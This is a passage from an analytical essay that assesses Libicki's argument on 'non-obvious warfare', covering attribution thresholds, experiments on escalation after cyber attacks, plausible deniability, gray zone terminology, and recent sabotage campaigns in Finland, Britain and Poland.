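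Libicki's threshold concerns one victim and one suspect. Baliga and colleagues show that the victim's confidence in one suspect depends on how all the others behave, and that the victim's threshold affects how often they attack. A victim that watches only its main enemy may therefore encourage the others to attack, which makes the main enemy's own attacks harder to attribute. However, the punished state cannot retaliate in the model, so the model is of little use for studying how a conflict might escalate.

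### Tests on cadets and voters

Sukin and Hedgecock studied escalation directly in an experiment with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read about an attack on US forces in Somalia in which the casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether the attack was armed or cyber, and whether it came from the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one response from a list ranging from doing nothing to physically attacking a state.

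The researchers counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to physical force, or from a proxy to the state behind it. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyber attack and 5.0 percent after an armed one. The figures were 27.5 percent after an attack by insurgents and 13.5 percent after an attack by Iran.

Part of the difference comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock measured it. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army had no harsher option to choose, while one who read about a cyber attack by insurgents had several. They therefore compared the answers with what random choice would have produced. After a cyber attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent escalated, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent escalated, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. The effect remains after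 this adjustment, but it is smaller than in the headline figures.

Cadets also favored less intense responses to deniable attacks. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent wanted a physical attack on Iran, but only 7 percent did when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, even though 71 percent of the cadets in that group thought the ties to Iran were strong. This was largely because cadets preferred to respond in kind. Still, a third of those who read about a cyber attack wanted to respond with physical force.

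The experiment does not test Libicki's response threshold, because it varied how easily Iran could deny the attack, not how sure the cadets were that Iran was responsible. It also cannot show what a president would do. Cadets study escalation and resemble the officer corps they will join, but they are more hawkish than civilians and have no field experience. As junior officers, they might help decide on a limited local response but would be unlikely to make strategic decisions.

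An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin 2023), comes closer to Libicki's question. They asked members of the public about attacks that differed in means, damage, how soon the victim discovered them and how certain it was of the attacker. Uncertain attribution and late discovery reduced support for retaliation, whether the attack was physical or cyber. The scale of the damage made no detectable difference. Libicki expected doubt to restrain victims, but he said little about the effect of late discovery, which gives an attacker a reason to stay undetected even if the victim will eventually identify it.

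*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) tested the idea of a threshold by estimating how certain 2,025 Americans needed to be about who attacked before they would support economic, diplomatic or military responses. Support fell as certainty fell, but it also depended on the suspect, since people gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals.

Some of this makes sense under the formula, because wrongly punishing an ally does more harm than wrongly punishing a rival. But if the investigators already considered the rival's motive when they stated their confidence, people who lower their standard because the suspect is a rival count that motive twice. Both studies surveyed the public, so they can show how much political pressure a government might face, but not how its leaders would weigh the evidence in private.

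### Hidden retaliation and accidental war

The victim's remaining option is to retaliate in secret. Libicki's 2011 article uses the example of late 2010, when North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. South Korea could have responded with a cyber attack on an important factory, although he concedes that North Korea had few networks to attack. To respond publicly, North Korea would have had to admit that someone had hacked it and show that the culprit was South Korea rather than, for example, the United States or Japan. Even if North Korea hit back in kind, Libicki thought a cyber exchange might be safer than "coming to blows."

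Libicki suggests that covert exchanges could give the covert services on both sides a shared interest in secrecy, because if either exposed the other, power and influence might shift toward the people who fight openly. But if both governments accept secret escalation, the damage may keep growing. If the exchange then becomes public, the next round of threats starts from that higher level.

Secret retaliation also makes a false positive harder to correct. A guilty state can guess why it was attacked, but an innocent one sees only an unprovoked attack from an unknown source. Baliga and colleagues mention this possibility without modeling it. If B attacks A and A mistakenly strikes C, the conflict spreads when C can trace the strike to A, but may stop there when C cannot.

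The record up to 2020 gave some support to the hope that victims would show restraint. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, report the optimists' argument that no cyber attack had yet warranted an armed response. A partial exception was Israel's 2019 bombing of a building that it said housed hackers working for Hamas, a group it was already fighting. Pessimists answered that attacks on hospitals, power grids and elections were bringing states closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime. Past restraint cannot show how victims would respond to attacks that caused such harm.

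Finally, Libicki worries that hidden attacks make everyone more suspicious. Once states disguise attacks as accidents, he writes, "many accidents will start to smell like attacks." Suppose that one satellite failure in 100 is caused by an attack. If attacks become 20 times as common while accidents stay the same, there are 20 attacks for every 99 accidents, and the chance that a given failure was an attack rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent. That is still far below the 90 percent threshold for the air strike. But in a crisis, leaders may fear that the failure is the start of a larger attack, which makes inaction more dangerous. If N rises from 10 to 90 in the earlier example, the threshold falls to 50 percent at the same time as people become quicker to see hostile intent.

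A third country trying to prevent a war could also lead victims to blame the wrong country. In 2011, Libicki imagined a state that secretly disrupts the surveillance and command systems of two countries on the brink of fighting, so that neither feels ready to attack. Each would probably blame the other, and either might conclude that an invasion was about to begin. A war could then start over disruption that neither country had caused.

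The United States made a mistake of this kind in February 1998, while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks, and the attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Defense Department at first blamed Iraq, and that the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

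## How was the article received, and has its argument held up?

The article seems to have attracted little direct comment. Time ran a short summary in 2012, mostly in Libicki's own words, repeating his warnings that hidden warfare corrodes military values and suits authoritarian states better than democracies. It ends by remarking that Stuxnet nonetheless "turned out to be pretty nifty." The remark points to a tension in the article more than it rebuts Libicki. He disapproves of hidden warfare in general, but his leading example is an attack that he thought made sense for whoever carried it out.

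Scholars who later worked on the same questions mostly did not cite the article. Baliga and colleagues cite Libicki's 2009 monograph instead, and the two main works on deniability discussed below don't cite him at all. These works can support or undercut his argument, but they were not written in response to it.

Libicki did not keep the term either. *The Convergence of Information Warfare* (Libicki, 2017), published in the same journal, neither uses "non-obvious warfare" nor cites the 2012 article. Much of the idea survives there as "ambiguity", which he describes as doubt over who is doing what and why. He lists it as one of four traits that cyber attacks tend to share with propaganda, jamming and surveillance. The other three are that results are hard to predict, attacks rarely kill anyone, and attackers are hard to put out of action because they need little equipment and can work from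 almost anywhere.

In 2017, Libicki also takes long campaigns more seriously than he did in 2012, when he argued that repetition would give the attacker away. He describes how a state might harass another society indefinitely. A victim that tolerates this at first is worse off even if it later identifies the attacker, because making an attacker stop is harder than discouraging it from starting. The attacker has a problem too, since it may be unable to promise credibly that the harassment will end. Libicki doesn't say that he has changed his mind, and he notes that there was no evidence yet that such a campaign could shift the balance of power. He suggests treating these attacks much like crime, by making them harder to carry out and keeping them at a tolerable level, without committing the victim to answer with force.

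By then, "gray zone" and "hybrid warfare" had become the usual labels. Libicki's 2017 article mentions the gray zone only in an endnote.

The term "gray zone" classifies hostile acts by how severe they are. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), Hal Brands defines gray zone conflict as coercive and aggressive activity that a state deliberately keeps below the threshold of open war. NSI's *The Characterization and Conditions of the Gray Zone* (2017) adds that the activity is ambiguous or obscures who is responsible. Libicki's term depends only on doubt. A nuclear bomb in a suitcase could be non-obvious warfare, but it would be far too destructive for the gray zone. Hoffman's *The Contemporary Spectrum of Conflict* (2015) counts China's use of maritime security forces around disputed islands as gray zone conflict, although there is rarely much doubt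 about whose ships they are.

"Hybrid warfare" originally meant a mixture of methods, and Hoffman applies it to enemies who combine conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime in the same fight. He calls Russia's activities in eastern Ukraine "anything but ambiguous," given the Russian armor and artillery there and more than 7,000 deaths by 2015. The term's meaning has since widened. Wither reports in *Hybrid Warfare Revisited* (2023) that writers usually apply it to Russian and Chinese coercion below the level of conventional war, which makes hybrid warfare hard to distinguish from the gray zone. European usage has moved closer to Libicki's subject. According to *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), Europeans use "hybrid threats" for coordinated violent and nonviolent methods that are often hard to detect and attribute.

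Libicki's term is more precise than either of these. But the broader labels became more common, perhaps because a government that faces propaganda, economic pressure and sabotage all at once has to worry about more than who is responsible.

### Does anyone have to believe the denial?

Libicki already doubted that plausible deniability protects an attacker much. He argues that it matters only if the victim needs something close to courtroom proof before it acts, or if the victim is relieved that the attacker isn't obvious, because then nobody will mistake its inaction for cowardice. Otherwise, the victim can infer who was responsible from means, motive and opportunity, and strike back without catching the attacker in the act.

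Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many famous covert operations were never plausibly deniable. They distinguish whether others can see a state's role from whether the state admits it. American directives ran the two together. In 1948, the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones in which American responsibility would not be evident and the government could plausibly disclaim it. British officials were more realistic in 1964, calling an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it and "deniable" if there was some evidence but ministers could still get away with a denial in Parliament or at the United Nations.

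Britain's secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen was deniable only in this weaker sense. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card.

A denial that nobody believes can still be useful if it spares both sides the pressure to escalate. Cormac and Aldrich cite February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria and the lack of acknowledgment helped defuse a potential crisis. This resembles Libicki's case of the relieved victim, except that both governments had a reason to keep up the denial.

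Cormac and Aldrich differ from Libicki more sharply when they argue that a state may want others to see what it is doing. In 1980, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that the intelligence service MI6 was arming the resistance in Afghanistan, because a denial would have given the Soviet Union one less reason to seek a political solution. Britain ended up hinting at more than it was doing. But such messages don't always get through. British raids in Indonesia in the 1960s did not deter Indonesia as intended, partly because communication within its army was poor.

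The evidence for all this comes from operations that became known, as Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge. Their cases show that an implausible denial can be useful, but not how often a plausible one succeeds, because the best-hidden operations are missing from the record, as Stuxnet would have been before its discovery.

Mumford (2020), in *Ambiguity in hybrid warfare*, argues that ambiguity serves mainly to block a legitimate response, and not necessarily to hide the attacker. A victim that strikes back before anyone has established who was responsible seems to be overreacting, but doing nothing invites further small attacks. This resembles Libicki's point that a victim may be certain who attacked it while the rest of the world is not. Mumford's main example is Crimea, where Western governments didn't believe Russia's denials but still did not respond with force, which he attributes partly to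 ambiguity.

Later events make this doubtful. When Russia openly invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, NATO countries still didn't send troops to fight, although they armed Ukraine and imposed heavy sanctions. The danger of war with a nuclear power can explain their restraint in both 2014 and 2022. Ambiguity may have made the 2014 sanctions slower or weaker, but it probably wasn't what ruled out force.

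### Are democracies bad at hidden warfare?

Libicki thought hidden warfare would corrode military values and diplomatic norms even if states used it only for good ends. Small teams have to carry it out and cut themselves off from their colleagues to prevent leaks, which leaves everyone else in the national security establishment unsure what is going on and who is behind it. He thought this was much better suited to authoritarian or failing states, where the intelligence services have escaped legitimate control, than to democracies. He also expected states with long-term reputations to be wary of having to lie when confronted.

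He offers no cases in support, and the most obvious one is awkward for him. If Sanger's report was right, two democracies built Stuxnet.

Cormac and Aldrich explain that elected leaders might like covert action because secrecy lets them avoid constitutional accountability for risky operations, while partial exposure makes them look decisive. After the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961, President Kennedy was astonished to find his approval rating at 82 percent. Cormac and Aldrich think he benefited from looking like a man of action, though people often rally around a president in a crisis anyway. Ronald Reagan promised voters he would "unleash" the CIA. More recently, unnamed US officials gave the press stories about classified drone strikes in Yemen. The stories helped build public support, while watchdog groups struggled to find out about civilian harm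 and the legal basis for the strikes.

This history is strong evidence against Libicki's claim if he meant that democracies would tend to avoid hidden warfare, but it supports him if he meant that such warfare damages democratic government, because leaders are drawn to these operations partly to escape scrutiny. They don't escape it entirely, because after major inquiries into the CIA, Congress required the president to report covert actions to it. This gives some legislators a say, but voters still aren't told.

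His argument about reputation is weaker, since a government often doesn't have to lie. It can refuse to comment, as Britain and the United States routinely do. Lancaster University's *Into the Grey* even lists concern for reputation among the reasons strong states choose deniable methods. Hiding an attack protects a state's reputation for as long as it works. The harm Libicki had in mind comes when a state has flatly denied its role and the truth then comes out, as happened to Moscow over the Donbas.

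Mumford shares Libicki's worry about diplomatic norms. He argues that ambiguity lets a state break rules in steps too small to provoke retaliation, which gradually shifts expectations of acceptable behavior. Cormac and Aldrich describe a related harm: covert action feeds conspiracy theories. During the insurgency in Iraq, one rumor held that the CIA was punishing the country by bringing in suicide bombers from Saudi Arabia and fighters from Afghanistan. Libicki expected this kind of suspicion. However, none of these writers measures the damage or separates it from the effect of open violations, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a much larger breach than anything Russia had tried to hide.

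There is even less evidence on military values. Libicki pictured small teams that isolate themselves, but some of the CIA's "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people, and American films and politicians now celebrate special forces. Such work may well harm soldiers, but it doesn't always isolate them as he described.

### Did attribution get easier?

Libicki's forecast that cyber attribution was unlikely to improve has not held up well. By 2017 he had softened it, writing that context may provide a strong clue and that attribution can be a problem if attackers take care to mask their involvement. The forecast rested mainly on how little the data in an attack reveals about its sender. But Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that investigators also draw on human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics, so attackers who leave nothing useful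 in the network can't be confident that these other sources won't identify them.

Some mistakes that expose attackers don't involve computers. *Crisis of Secrecy* (De Buchet, 2025) recounts how investigators discovered that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had given its operatives consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade, so anyone who identified one operative had a lead on others. Cyber investigations have also become more specific. In July 2018, US prosecutors indicted twelve GRU officers by name over hacking during the 2016 presidential election. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one was far more detailed than any Estonia could make against anyone in Moscow in 2007.

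An attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025 shows that attribution has improved but still falls short. Hackers tried to damage equipment at more than 30 wind and solar sites and at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Within about a month, investigators had published evidence pointing to Russia, but they disagreed about which Russian group was responsible. The security firm ESET suspected, with medium confidence, Sandworm, a team in Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, linked the attack to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

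This disagreement hardly matters to a government deciding whether to sanction Russia, but it matters more if the government wants to punish the people responsible or find out who gave the order. Successes like this one are also weak evidence of how often attacks are attributed overall, because nobody can count the attacks that victims never noticed or mistook for faults.

It is unclear whether artificial intelligence will help attackers or investigators more. It could blur the clues that Libicki used to tell government teams from amateurs, since an amateur with a capable model can also work around the clock and try many new tricks. But attackers who use a company's model leave records with that company, unless they download the model and run it on their own machines. In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude for most of the work in a spying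 campaign against about thirty targets, and it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had not published the technical details they needed to check the report.

### Sabotage in Europe

Knowing who attacked doesn't necessarily stop the next attack. NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) warned that better attribution technology would not always improve deterrence, and Baliga and colleagues found the same in their model. Recent sabotage in Europe raises this problem outside cyberspace, and it also tests Libicki's claim that a sustained campaign can't stay hidden.

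In October 2023, a ship's dragging anchor broke the Balticconnector, a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. Investigators soon identified a Chinese ship. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, the ship escaped into Russian waters because the authorities had no agreed plan for responding, not because they lacked ships. Chinese investigators later accepted that the ship caused the damage but blamed a storm. There is little doubt about which ship broke the pipeline, but nobody has publicly established that the crew did it on purpose, let alone that a state told them to.

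Finland moved faster after the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil products, damaged a power cable and several telecommunications cables on Christmas Day 2024. Finnish forces boarded the ship within a day. But in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of the ship's officers for lack of jurisdiction, which left the question of a Russian role unresolved. On December 31, 2025, Finland seized another ship over damage to a cable to Estonia.

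Libicki's argument about repetition assumes that each attack gives the victim another chance to trace it. In the Baltic, identifying the ship has been easier than establishing whether there was an attack at all, since ships sometimes drag their anchors by accident. Repeated incidents make coincidence harder to believe, but they don't prove that any particular one was deliberate.

The evidence of Russian involvement is stronger for some of the arson. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The organizer, Dylan Earl, had been working for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. He admitted offenses under Britain's National Security Act, and in October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. The case established the Russian connection in far more detail than anyone has for the cable incidents, though the court did not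 try whoever gave the instructions in Russia.

Poland offers a better test of whether exposure stops a campaign. In May 2025, its government announced that Russian intelligence had ordered the fire that destroyed a large Warsaw shopping center a year earlier, and it closed Russia's consulate in Kraków. Six months later, an explosion damaged a railway line that carries supplies toward Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that two Ukrainians working for Russian intelligence were responsible and had fled to Belarus, and Poland closed the last Russian consulate in the country. Russia denied involvement. These are government accusations, not court findings, but if they are right, Russia continued its campaign after Poland publicly blamed it.

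Libicki was right that a long campaign would draw suspicion to the attacker, and that proxies are a partial exception, because police can catch an arsonist without finding out who paid him. But he seems to have assumed that an attacker would have to stop once the victim knew who it was. An attacker can accept being suspected, or even want it if the aim is tacit coercion, as long as it expects the victim to do no more than close consulates and jail recruits.

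The Council on Foreign Relations argues that every public attribution makes the next attack riskier for the attacker, by weakening its denials and narrowing its diplomatic options. That is plausible, and Russia might have carried out more attacks if nobody had named it. But the Polish case suggests that the added risk can be too small to stop an attacker who can recruit replacements cheaply. Governments also can't use this method when they don't know whom to name, as with the drones over Belgium.
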